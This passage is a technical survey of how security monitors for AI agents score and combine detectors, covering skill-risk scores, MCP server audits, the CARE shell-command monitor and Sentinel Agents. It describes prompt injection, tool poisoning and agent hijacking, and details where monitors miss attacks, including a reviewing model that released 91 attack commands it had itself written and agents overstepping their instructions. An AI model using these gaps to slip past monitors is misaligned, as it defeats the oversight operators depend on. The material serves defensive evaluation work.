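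In the companion paper, Hossain and colleagues are more cautious about the perfect result. They calculate that, with only 22 harmless skills, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%. At that rate, a marketplace of 60,000 mostly harmless skills would produce roughly 9,000 false alarms. They also acknowledge that they did not tune the thresholds on separate data and that the weights are a design choice.

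They argue that the ranking barely depends on those weights. The average memory-poisoning skill scores 6.65 with the published weights and 6.59 with equal ones, but its five ratings are nearly the same, so almost any weights would give a similar score. The skill that combines hijacking and private keys is a better test because its ratings are uneven. With equal weights, it would score exactly 4.0 and be reclassified as suspicious.

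The score is designed to place few evaluations in its top bands. Among 1,299 live evaluations, it put 48 in the top two bands, while CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, put 164 there. According to the companion paper, its score rises only when several dimensions align, whereas CVSS can rate a skill "high" for its effects as code alone. CVSS version 4.0 looks up combinations of findings in a table of 270 scores, rather than using a weighted sum, and then adjusts the result downward. Its designers could therefore give a particular combination a high score directly.

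### A build gate that stays open

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) rates servers by what they can do. Its audit searches a server's code and tool descriptions for abilities the server may not need for its task, such as running commands, writing files or opening network connections. It adds up the findings, weighted by severity and confidence, to produce a score out of 100 and a level from low to critical.

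The audit detected something in 367 (75%) of 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools (tools with hostile instructions in their descriptions). Yet it rated 92.3% of the samples low and the other 7.7% medium, with an average score of about 10 and a maximum of 49. Samples had only 1.35 findings on average, and one or two findings add few points on a scale designed for many.

This matters for the automatic gate that the paper proposes, which stops developers from adding a server to their product if its level is critical. None of the 491 samples would have triggered it, nor would any of the nine deliberately vulnerable servers in a second test, even after the audit had run them in a sandbox. The highest score among the nine was 65.3, or "high", for a server that executes code supplied by an attacker. Lowering the gate to "medium" would stop all nine, but Huang and colleagues report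 no test on harmless servers, so it is unknown how many of those it would also stop.

### Multipliers and a cap

One way to keep severe findings from being averaged away is to multiply the average when a threat has an especially worrying feature. MCPThreatHive, a platform that collects reports of threats to MCP systems, does this when it scores kinds of attack to help a security team decide what to deal with first. Its base score R combines four factors.

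| Factor | Weight | Direct prompt injection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of impact, on seven levels | 0.35 | 6/7 | 0.300 |
| Attack success rate | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| Persistence | 0.20 | 0.75 (lasts for the session) | 0.150 |
| Ease of exploitation | 0.15 | 1.0 (trivial) | 0.150 |
| **Base score R** | **1.00** | | **0.855** |

The platform then multiplies R by 1.20 for attacks that work through the model's reading of text, 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools, or 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. It multiplies the result by 10 and caps it at 10. Direct prompt injection comes to 0.855 × 1.20 × 10 = 10.26, capped at 10.0. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical.

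The cap erases differences among the worst threats. With the 1.20 multiplier, every base score from 0.834 upward becomes 10.0. An attack with the maximum on all four factors would score 12.0 without the cap, but with it the attack ties with direct prompt injection. Both are rated critical either way, but a team that wants to know which critical threat to handle first can sort by the uncapped score.

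Shen and colleagues don't specify what happens when an attack qualifies for more than one multiplier. If an operator applied all three, the combined factor would be 1.52, enough to raise a medium base score of 0.66 to the cap.

Multipliers also do little for cases where averaging hides a severe finding, because they raise scores in proportion and so add most to those that are already high. The skill whose only top rating is for hijacking would go from 2.2 to 2.7 with a multiplier of 1.20, and to 3.4 with all three multipliers, and in both cases it would still be rated benign.

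The evidence for the scoring formula is thin. The paper tests the platform on one known incident, a 2025 attack through GitHub's MCP server. The platform assigned the same threat categories as human experts, but the test did not check its score.

### A minimum score

A more direct remedy is to keep the average and add a hard rule, as *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for agent skills, does. Its security score is the plain average of three pass rates, for abnormal behavior, permissions and sensitive data. A skill that passes every check in the first two groups but only 40% of those on sensitive data scores 80, just high enough to be labeled "caution" rather than "risky". But the label "pass" requires a score of 100, so a skill that fails even one check can't receive it.

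Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response*, give the general formula. Their framework, from July 2026, protects ordinary web applications against users who are properly logged in but request something they have no right to, for example by changing the order number in a request to see someone else's order. It scores six kinds of evidence from 0 to 1, including the user's past access to the record and the sensitivity of the operation, and combines them as follows:

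Total = max(Σ wᵢxᵢ, h)

Here h is the highest minimum score attached to any high-risk condition that the request has triggered, or 0 if it has triggered none. The weighted sum can still raise the total above h, but mild findings can no longer lower it below h.

Suppose the Skill Agentic Risk Score had a minimum of 4.0 for any skill with a 3 for hijacking. The skill with the lone top rating would score max(2.2, 4.0) = 4.0, which is suspicious. With a minimum of 7.0, it would be rated malicious. Scores already above the minimum, such as the inbox cleaner's 7.2, wouldn't change.

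A better rule might follow the web framework more closely by requiring a combination of evidence. In that framework, a sensitive operation on a record that the user has no history of accessing triggers a minimum, but an unusual network address alone never does. For skills, the minimum could apply when hijacking is rated 3 and data sensitivity is rated at least 2. This would raise the skill with the private keys from 3.9 to 4.0 and leave the one that reads only public data at 2.2.

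In the test by Lin and colleagues, the full framework caught 998 of 1,000 unauthorized requests, compared with 586 without the minimum. The accuracy figures imply that neither version raised any false alarms on 1,000 normal requests.

It would probably cause some false alarms elsewhere. Scripts generated all 2,000 requests on a local test system, half of them attacks, and the paper says that the rules and thresholds would need recalibration for any other application. Even on similar traffic, zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000.

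### When the trigger is wrong

A minimum score removes the protection that averaging gives against an analyzer's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives a skill a 3 for hijacking, the mistake adds at most 2.2 points under the ordinary formula but determines the verdict under a minimum score. The benchmark's judges disagreed considerably on the hijacking rating, with averages from 0.70 to 1.83 for the same skills.

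Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, show how much the choice of trigger matters across a marketplace. They compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files against about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyzer searches for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and declared abilities. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

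If every SkillSpector flag triggered a minimum of 4.0, at least 19,223 skills, or 28% of the marketplace, would need a closer look. If every flag triggered a block, all of those skills would become unavailable, although the marketplace had judged only 14 of them malicious in its own review.

Requiring all three scanners to agree would reduce false alarms but miss most of the attacks. Of the 206 skills the review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, so this rule could catch at most 14. Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners inspecting different things, so a lone flag may well be correct. These data don't establish how often lone flags are correct, because the final review was also automated and used the scanners' findings as input.

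A false trigger does the least harm when it leads only to another check. A minimum score of 4.0 seems to work this way in the benchmark's system, where suspicious skills go to the sandbox. But Hossain and colleagues admit a skill to the sandbox only if an independent scanner, such as VirusTotal or the marketplace's own ClawScan, has also flagged it. Of the 19 prompt-injection skills in their test, ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none. With those two scanners, the other 16 would never reach the sandbox, even if a minimum score had marked them all as suspicious.

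## CARE: weights and thresholds tested on shell commands

The ClawHub comparison did not establish how often a lone finding is correct. *CARE*, published in July 2026, tests a system that gives a composite score to shell commands, the lines of text a coding agent uses to delete files, install software or contact other machines. The system's developers scored 549 commands with known labels, taken from collections of attacks and of ordinary work. They then changed the weights, moved the threshold and removed the analyzers one at a time, counting the errors after each change.

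CARE evaluates each command in isolation, before it runs. It has enough information about the file system to work out where a path leads, but it has no access to the user's request, the conversation or any earlier command.

### Four analyzers and two thresholds

CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, which undoes common disguises without running anything. Four analyzers then each return a score from 0 to 1.

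- **Structure** examines how the parts of the command fit together. Passing text straight to a program that will execute it scores 1.0, and an ordinary link between two tools scores 0.05.
- **Meaning**, which the paper calls the semantic layer, looks up the command's first word in a dictionary of about 250. Reading scores 0, copying files 0.15, network transfers 0.40, launching further code 0.60 and destroying data 1.0. Some options raise the score. A word missing from the dictionary gets 0.35.
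- **Paths** considers which files the command touches. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70, while any access to stored passwords or private keys scores at least 0.85.
- **Patterns** compares the command with 139 rules for known attack techniques. It multiplies each rule's confidence by 1.0 if the rule comes from MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalog of attackers' techniques), by 0.85 if it comes from GTFOBins (a catalog of ordinary programs that attackers misuse), and by 0.60 if the developers wrote it themselves.

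Structure, paths and patterns each return their highest finding, so a mild finding can't dilute a severe one within the same analyzer. Between analyzers, CARE takes a weighted average:

S = 0.1 × structure + 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns

A command that scores below 0.15 gets "allow", one from 0.15 to below 0.35 gets "warn", and one at 0.35 or above gets "deny".

On Proxilion's scale these thresholds would be 15 and 35, compared with Proxilion's own 50, 70 and 90. Their low values make up for much of the masking that averaging causes. A score of 0.5 from any one of the three main analyzers is enough for a warning, but even a score of 1.0 contributes only 0.30, which is too little for a denial on its own. Structure can contribute at most 0.10, too little even for a warning, but a hard rule denies any command that CARE can't parse and that contains high-risk words.

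### A harmless copy and a harmful script

The paper gives the individual scores for two commands that both fall in the warn band. The harmless one uses rsync, a standard copying tool, to send a folder of finished software to another server. The harmful one sets a script to run when the shell session ends, which an attacker can use to keep code running on the machine.

| Analyzer | Weight | Copy: score | Copy: contribution | Script: score | Script: contribution |
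|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Paths | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patterns | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| **Composite** | **1.0** | | **0.345** | | **0.180** |

The harmless copy scores almost twice as high as the attack script, so no threshold could allow the copy and stop the script. The copy's score is only 0.005 short of a denial. Two analyzers respond to the copy, both because it sends data to another machine, while only one responds to the script.

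The static version of CARE, which uses no language model, blocks commands marked as warnings as well as those marked as denials, so its upper threshold has no effect on what runs. The full version first applies three hard rules to commands in the warn band. It denies any command that matches a strong catalog rule, belongs to a high-risk class with a meaning score of at least 0.70, or touches a protected path in a dangerous way. It sends each remaining command to a language model, along with the command's score and the rules it triggered, and instructs the model to deny when uncertain. The model allowed the copy and denied the script.

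An operator could instead show warnings to the user, but people are poor at spotting dangerous commands. In a blind test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) planted among their permission prompts. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### The main test

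The main test has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands (137) come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack simulations, and most of the safe ones (299) come from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. The developers tuned the weights and thresholds on 1,313 other commands and kept commands from the same template on the same side of the split. Tuning on separate commands follows the advice in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) to fix the decision rule during development, because a threshold chosen on the test data makes the results look better than they are.

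The static version of *CARE* caught 167 of the 220 attacks (75.91%) and blocked six of the 329 safe commands (1.82%). It took 0.34 milliseconds per command on average. A language model that judged every command caught fewer attacks (67.27%), blocked more safe commands (11.25%) and took about 46 milliseconds.

The attacks are probably somewhat easier for CARE than attacks elsewhere would be. Atomic Red Team organizes its simulations by MITRE's catalog of techniques, and 92 of CARE's 139 rules cite the same catalog. Splitting the commands by template keeps near-copies from appearing on both sides of the split, but the rules and most of the attacks still share a list of techniques.

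In the full version, 117 commands fell in the warn band. The hard rules denied 94 of them, and the language model reviewed the other 23. The model confirmed 20 denials and released three commands, all harmless rsync copies, which cut the false-positive rate to 0.91% without changing detection. The average time rose to 2.32 milliseconds because the reviewed commands took far longer than the rest.

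The improvement from 1.82% to 0.91% is not statistically significant (p = 0.25). McNemar's test compares two systems only on the cases where one is right and the other wrong. There were three such cases, all in favor of the full version. If the two versions were equally good, all three cases would favor the same one a quarter of the time. The model had only six false positives to correct, so the main test was unlikely to show a convincing benefit. The three cases were also similar rsync commands, which are little evidence of how well the model would handle other kinds of harmless work. An exception for copies to known servers might have achieved the same result without a model.

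### Changing the weights

The developers next varied the weights in the static version, leaving the warn threshold at 0.15.

| Weights: meaning / paths / patterns / structure | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.1 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% |
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 76.36% | 1.82% | 85.28% |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 76.82% | 2.74% | 84.92% |
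| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 / 0 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 83.69% |
| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 / 0 | 73.18% | 1.82% | 83.20% |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 / 0 | 55.91% | 1.82% | 70.49% |

Small changes to the weights make little difference. The weights in the second row catch one more attack than the default, but they add up to 1.1, so they raise scores overall instead of shifting weight between analyzers. Equal weights catch two more attacks than the default but also block three more safe commands. Giving patterns a weight of 0.6 catches 44 fewer attacks and removes no false positives.

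In the fourth row, which gives meaning a weight of 0.6, CARE misses seven attacks instead of 53 but blocks 76 safe commands instead of six. An operator would soon notice the difference, but F1, the paper's headline measure, falls by only 1.3 points.

### Why F1 hides the difference

F1 combines the detection rate and precision in one number, their harmonic mean. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false positives)

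For the default weights this gives 334 / (334 + 53 + 6) = 84.99%, and with the higher weight on meaning it gives 426 / (426 + 7 + 76) = 83.69%. The second version makes more errors in total, 83 instead of 59, but it also catches more attacks, so its score is only slightly lower.

The formula counts a missed attack and a false positive as equally bad. It also uses the raw counts from the test, where 40% of the commands are attacks. Such a high share is normal in this field. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of them varied that share.

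Suppose instead that one command in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million commands, the default version would miss 241 attacks and block about 18,200 harmless commands. The version with more weight on meaning would miss 32 attacks and block about 230,800 harmless ones. F1 would be 7.6% for the first and 0.8% for the second, a ninefold difference, although the two versions looked almost equal in the test.

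*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* recommends replacing F1 with expected cost, which assigns a cost to each kind of error and adds up the costs, weighted by how often each error occurs. In the test, the heavier weight on meaning prevents 46 misses and adds 70 false positives, so it lowers expected cost if a missed attack is assigned more than about 1.5 times the cost of a false positive. If only one command in 1,000 is an attack, that ratio must exceed about 1,000. A ratio that high could be right for a command that wipes a production database, but hardly for one that fills a temporary folder.

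### Moving the threshold

The threshold matters more than small changes in the weights. In the sweep below, the static version blocks everything that scores at or above the lower threshold.

| Lower threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% | 82.08% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 83.69% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% | 77.51% |
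| 0.25 | 48.18% | 1.82% | 63.86% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% | 51.97% |

A threshold of 0.10 gives the same error rates as a weight of 0.6 on meaning. The most likely cause is the score of 0.35 for a word missing from the dictionary. This score contributes 0.105 at the default weight, which is above 0.10 but below 0.15, and 0.21 at a weight of 0.6. Either change would block every command whose first word isn't in the dictionary. Network transfers, which score 0.40, would also exceed the threshold, but they already do so at a weight of 0.4, where the results barely change.

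If this explanation is right, most of the 53 missed attacks began with a word missing from the dictionary, and so did dozens of the safe commands. Adding those words would then help more than adjusting weights, because it could give the attacks and the safe commands different scores. Changing a weight or threshold would flag or pass both groups together.

Raising the threshold is worse than lowering it. At 0.25 instead of 0.15, CARE misses 61 more attacks and still blocks the same six safe commands, so the change would not help an operator who wants fewer false alarms. Five of those six commands score at least 0.30, while 141 of the 220 attacks score less than that.

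This also affects *CARE*'s two alternative modes, "strict" with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20, and "auto" with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50. If the operator blocks all warnings, strict mode stops 23% of the safe commands in this test, and auto mode misses 35% of the attacks. Both modes need a reviewer for the warn band, and strict mode would send that reviewer many harmless commands.

### Removing one analyzer at a time

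| Analyzer removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | |
| Structure | 73.18% | 1.82% | 83.20% | −1.79 |
| Meaning | 42.27% | 1.82% | 58.31% | −26.68 |
| Paths | 52.73% | 1.52% | 68.04% | −16.95 |
| Patterns | 60.91% | 0.30% | 75.49% | −9.50 |

The meaning analyzer contributes the most by far. Without it, CARE catches 93 attacks instead of 167. The structure analyzer adds only six detections, although the other analyzers depend on the same parsing step to find command names and paths.

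The benefit of patterns is less clear than the 9.5-point drop makes it seem. Without patterns, CARE misses another 33 attacks but blocks only one safe command instead of six. If one command in 1,000 were an attack, removing patterns would raise precision from 4% to about 17% and F1 from 7.6% to about 26%. F1 would then favor removing the analyzer, the reverse of the test result. This is a weak argument for removing it, because it relies on five safe commands and ignores the extra missed attacks. But it shows that a ranking by F1 may change between a test set and a real system.

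Another test removed the pattern rules by source. Without the 92 MITRE rules, CARE detected 17 fewer attacks and produced five fewer false positives. Without the 16 rules that the developers wrote, it detected 15 fewer attacks and produced the same number of false positives. CARE gives the developers' rules the lowest factor, 0.60, yet in this test they added nearly as many detections as the MITRE rules and no false positives. The developers wrote them for dangers that the catalogs didn't cover, so some of this success may reflect the developers' familiarity with similar commands.

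### One attack in 1,000 commands

If one command in 1,000 is an attack, the full version's 0.91% false-positive rate gives a precision of about 8% by the base-rate formula. It would block about 12 harmless commands for every attack it stops. *CARE* gives a more favorable estimate, using a base rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 commands, the full version would then stop 76 attacks, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless commands, a precision of 46%.

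Both estimates depend on three false positives among 329 safe commands. The 95% interval for the false positive rate is roughly 0.3% to 2.6%, so if one command in 1,000 is an attack, precision could be anywhere from about 20% down to 3%.

Testing more harmless commands would narrow the interval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for a two-stage language-model check, measured on 10,000 real tool calls made by its employees' coding agents. A sample that large gives an interval of only about 0.3% to 0.5%. The calls also came from agents at work, whereas most of CARE's safe commands came from a collection built for translating English into shell commands. Anthropic's test is weaker on detection. It had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and the check missed 17% of them.

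### Commands from other sources

The developers also tested *CARE* on three collections of dangerous commands outside the main test, each paired with an equal number of safe ones. The results for the full version are below. The detection rates for GTFOBins and Exploit-DB are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Dangerous commands | Number | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
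|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins: misuse of ordinary programs | 69 | 59% | 13.04% | 68.91% |
| Disguised versions of known attacks | 250 | 91% | 11.60% | 88.62% |
| Exploit-DB: published exploits | 123 | 54% | 8.13% | 66.33% |

CARE handles disguised commands well, which suggests that its rewriting step works on the kinds of disguise tested. It has more trouble with published exploits, where a list of 22 fixed text patterns did better, with an F1 of 81.52% and a false-positive rate of 1.63%. The developers explain that these exploits reuse stock phrases, which simple matching finds easily.

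The false-positive rates are 9 to 14 times the 0.91% in the main test. The safe commands came from a pool of 547 that deliberately included 170 dangerous-looking ones, such as a command to delete temporary files. Real agents run commands like these, so the false-positive rate in real use may be higher than in the main test but lower than with this pool. With a false-positive rate of 11.6% and one attack per 1,000 commands, fewer than 1% of CARE's blocks would stop an attack.

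The last set of tests enforces the monitor's decisions, blocking some commands and running the rest. The developers gave a language model 600 attack requests, collected the commands it wrote, and executed them on an isolated machine. Without a monitor, 449 ran successfully (74.83%). With the static version of CARE, 224 did, a "realised harm" rate of 37.33%. This rate counts any attack command that passes the monitor and runs successfully, so it is better for comparing monitors than for estimating damage.

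With model review switched on, the rate rose to 52.50%. The model released 92 commands that the static version had blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully. In the main test, it had released no attacks. The developers suggest that the model may be lenient here because the same model wrote the commands. It was also somewhat lenient in the main test when they switched off the hard rule for protected paths. The model then reviewed 88 commands instead of 23, and the full version caught 13 fewer attacks.

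The evidence for adding the model is therefore weak. With it, there were three fewer false positives in the main test and six fewer refusals across 300 single-command tasks, but 91 more attack commands ran. An operator who is mainly worried about attacks would do better with the static version.

CARE's reviewer has to judge a file transfer without knowing whether the user asked for one, and a reviewer with more context might do better. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a monitor that plans which tools a task needs and flags departures from the plan. A language model then reviews each flagged call alongside the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls. It released 22% to 25% of the harmless flagged calls and none of the 226 to 242 harmful ones. These calls came from recorded runs of an older agent,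 and the attacks were not designed to fool the reviewer.

### False positives over several turns

A refusal doesn't necessarily end a task, because the agent can try another command. *CARE* measured this on 300 harmless tasks, first with one command per task and then with up to five turns. For comparison, it included Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM that wasn't designed for shell commands.

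| Monitor | Solved, one command | Solved, up to five turns | Refusals, one command | Refusals, up to five turns | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.33% | 65.33% | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |
| CARE, static | 55.67% | 64.33% | 7 | 16 | 1.74 |
| CARE, full | 57.00% | 65.33% | 1 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Granite Guardian | 36.67% | 49.33% | 131 | 529 | 2.86 |

Both versions of CARE barely hinder the agent. With Granite Guardian, refusals quadruple over five turns and the agent needs 69% more turns per task than without a monitor. The extra turns recover some of the lost work, narrowing the gap in solved tasks from about 21 points to 16.

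With Granite Guardian as the monitor, the agent solved 48 fewer of the 300 tasks than it did without a monitor. Retrying would have helped far more if each refusal had been independent of the last. Granite Guardian refused 44% of the single commands, so the chance of five independent refusals in a row would be under 2%, or about five tasks. The agent probably kept proposing similar commands, which the monitor refused for the same reason. If so, multiplying a per-command error rate over a session overstates how many sessions have at least one false positive, but understates how badly the affected sessions go.

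The damage depends on whether the blocked action eventually goes through. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on agents, tested a guard that can hold a call until the agent completes a step such as asking the user to confirm. Across 1,242 harmless episodes, the guard blocked 175 authorized calls that later went through and 147 that never did. Those 147 calls came from 101 episodes, 100 of which failed. Some would have failed without the guard, since it raised total failures by only 83.

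Claude Code's auto mode limits repeated refusals. It returns each refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the chance of three independent errors in a row would be about one in 16 million. But errors that repeat, as Granite Guardian's appear to, would reach the limit much more often. When the agent runs without a user to ask, reaching the limit ends the process, so a single misjudged task could still end the whole session.

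## Sentinel Agents and ShieldMCP: other ways to combine detectors

Small changes to CARE's weights had little effect on its results, so a designer might ask whether a monitor needs weights at all. The alternative is for each detector to give a yes-or-no verdict and for a logical rule to combine the verdicts. Four rules are common:

- Logical OR flags an event if any detector flags it.
- Logical AND flags it only if every detector does.
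- A majority vote flags it if more than half of them do.
- A cascade runs the detectors in order, and an early one can settle a case so that the later ones never see it.

With three detectors, OR requires one vote, a majority requires two, and AND requires all three. These rules are still sums with equal weights, but each detector rounds its score to 0 or 1 before the scores are added.

If each of the four analyzers flags a call at 50 or above, only data flow flags the email with the customer data, because it scored 95 and the others scored 20 or less. OR therefore stops the email, while a majority vote and AND let it through. The email to the new supplier scored 20 on every analyzer, so it passes under all three rules.

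### Three detectors and 1,000 messages

Sentinel Agents is a design for monitoring the messages that several AI agents exchange in a shared conversation, for example while planning a trip. A sentinel reads the messages and alerts a coordinator, which can quarantine the sender. Gosmar and Dahl first tested the idea in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), using 162 synthetic attacks, but did not measure false positives or each detector's contribution. Their revised version of November 2026 reports a much better test, on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. All the figures below come from the revision.

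The sentinel combines four text rules, a behavioral check and a language model. The text rules look for phrases typical of attacks. The behavioral check flags a sender who posts more than eight messages in ten seconds, and looks for repeated probing or odd message lengths within a conversation. The language model reads each message in context and returns five risk scores from 0 to 1, one for each kind of attack. The model flags a message if the risk of prompt injection is at least 0.70 or any other risk is at least 0.50. Gosmar and Dahl ran the test with two small open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B.

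The attacks consist of 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations (false or unsupported statements, and prompts meant to produce them), 50 cases of tool abuse and 50 identity attacks. Some of the harmless messages deliberately contain phrases that the text rules are designed to detect, such as quoted attacks.

In the table, AND combines only the text rules and the model. OR and the majority vote use all three components. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

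| Model | Policy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text rules alone | 26.0% | 10.0% (7.5–12.6) | 38.2% (33.3–43.4) |
| Gemma 4 | Model alone | 83.8% | 11.4% (8.7–14.5) | 85.9% (83.2–88.5) |
| Gemma 4 | OR | 83.8% | 16.8% (13.7–20.2) | 83.5% (80.8–86.2) |
| Gemma 4 | AND | 26.0% | 4.6% (2.8–6.7) | 39.8% (34.9–45.0) |
| Gemma 4 | Majority | 31.6% | 4.6% (2.8–6.7) | 46.4% (40.7–52.5) |
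| Gemma 4 | Cascade | 83.8% | 11.4% (8.7–14.3) | 85.9% (83.2–88.2) |
| Qwen3 | Model alone | 43.4% | 2.2% (1.0–3.4) | 59.6% (54.6–64.4) |
| Qwen3 | OR | 55.2% | 11.6% (9.1–14.6) | 66.2% (62.1–70.1) |
| Qwen3 | AND | 19.8% | 0.6% (0.0–1.4) | 32.9% (27.9–38.1) |
| Qwen3 | Majority | 19.8% | 0.6% (0.0–1.4) | 32.9% (27.9–38.1) |
| Qwen3 | Cascade | 46.4% | 4.6% (2.9–6.6) | 61.5% (56.4–66.4) |

No policy beats Gemma 4 alone, and only the cascade matches it. The OR policy and the cascade both raise F1 with Qwen3, though the cascade's two-point gain is well within the uncertainty.

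The test puts the text rules at a disadvantage. They caught 130 of the 180 attacks labeled easy and none of the others, but the difficulty labels largely depend on whether an attack contains the phrases the rules look for. Language models may also have had an advantage, because a language model wrote the messages. The table is therefore better evidence of how the policies work than of how useful text rules are on real traffic.

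### OR, AND and the majority vote

Combining Gemma 4 with the other components by OR caught no more attacks, because Gemma had already caught every attack they caught, but it added false positives. The text rules flagged 50 harmless messages and Gemma flagged 57, with 23 in common, so together they flagged 50 + 57 − 23 = 84. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about six, so some harmless messages evidently tend to trigger both.

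Qwen3 missed many more attacks. The text rules recovered 31 of them and the behavioral check 28, but false positives rose by 47. That increase seems acceptable when half the messages are attacks, but if one message in 1,000 were an attack, OR would produce about 800 extra false alarms for each extra attack it caught, and precision would fall from 1.9% to 0.5%.

AND has the opposite problem. With Qwen3, it caught only 19.8% of the attacks, because the text rules and the model both had to flag a message. Of the 102 messages it flagged, 99 were attacks, a precision of 97.1%. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 3%, still the highest of any policy in the table.

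The majority vote behaves much like AND here, although it should be a compromise between AND and OR. The 1,000 messages belong to 946 conversations, so the behavioral check rarely has any history to examine and almost never votes to flag. A message therefore usually gets two of the three votes only when the text rules and the model both flag it. With Qwen3, the majority vote and AND give identical results.

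*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse the web, shows the same pattern with more detectors. It combines five detectors for text and five for images.

| | Best single detector | OR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: detection rate | 27.7% | 30.8% | 5.9% |
| Text: false-positive rate | 0.11% | 1.70% | 0% |
| Images: detection rate | 38.1% | 49.8% | 1.2% |
| Images: false-positive rate | 0.21% | 13.8% | 0% |

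Two of the five text detectors caught nothing, so a majority vote required the other three to agree. OR caught about three more text attacks in every 100 than the best single detector, with roughly 15 times as many false positives. The detectors mostly flagged different harmless texts, so the false-positive rate under OR was almost the sum of the five detectors' rates. The gain in detection was larger on images, but few operators could tolerate a false-positive rate of 13.8%.

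Merging detectors before applying OR can limit this growth. *CAITLYN* (2026), which describes a system that writes its own defenses against new injection attacks, compared an ensemble of separate model-based detectors with a merged version. The merged version uses two model calls and flags an input if either call flags it. Merging cut the false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.2%, while the detection rate stayed within 2.2 percentage points of the ensemble's. The system's text signatures alone produced no false positives but caught only 3.2% to 48.4% of attacks, depending on the collection.

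### Two kinds of cascade

In the Sentinel cascade, two of the four text rules can flag a message on their own, and the model classifies all other messages. Gosmar and Dahl chose the two rules that looked most precise from their wording, before counting any results. Those two rules flagged 89 of the 1,000 messages.

This cascade gives the same verdicts as OR with the less trusted components left out. With Gemma 4, leaving them out removed all 27 false positives that OR had added. With Qwen3, the two trusted rules added 15 detections and 12 false positives, so at least 12 of the 89 messages classified by these rules alone were harmless. An operator should measure a rule's precision before relying on it alone for a verdict.

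The cascade also saves time. The text rules take a fraction of a millisecond, while Gemma 4 took an average of 9.47 seconds per message on the test laptop. Skipping the model for 89 messages would save about 14 minutes out of 2 hours and 38 minutes. The saving would be smaller on ordinary traffic, because the rules settle only the messages they flag, and most traffic is harmless. To save much more, the first stage would also have to clear harmless messages without running the model, and any attack it cleared by mistake would be missed.

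A cascade can also run the other way, with a cheap detector that flags many inputs and a better one that reviews those flags. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in legal contracts, used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 first and sent whatever it flagged to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The false-positive rate fell to zero, and detection stayed at 90.0%. On a set of harmless control documents, the share flagged fell from 80% to zero. The cascade cost 6.5 times less than running Opus on everything.

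This second arrangement is a logical AND, because both models must flag a document. It worked because Haiku missed few attacks and Opus confirmed every attack it received. The Sentinel version of AND failed at the first stage. Gemma 4 confirmed all 130 attacks that the text rules had flagged and dismissed 27 of the rules' 50 false positives, but the rules had already missed the other 370 attacks. The second stage can also fail, as it did when CARE's reviewer released 91 attack commands that then ran.

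### Adjusting a threshold before adding a detector

Qwen3's low detection rate had a simpler remedy than any of these combinations. Gosmar and Dahl divided each of the model's five risk scores by its cut-off and took the largest result, so a message that reached any cut-off scored at least 1. They then chose a new threshold using half of the messages and tested it on the other half.

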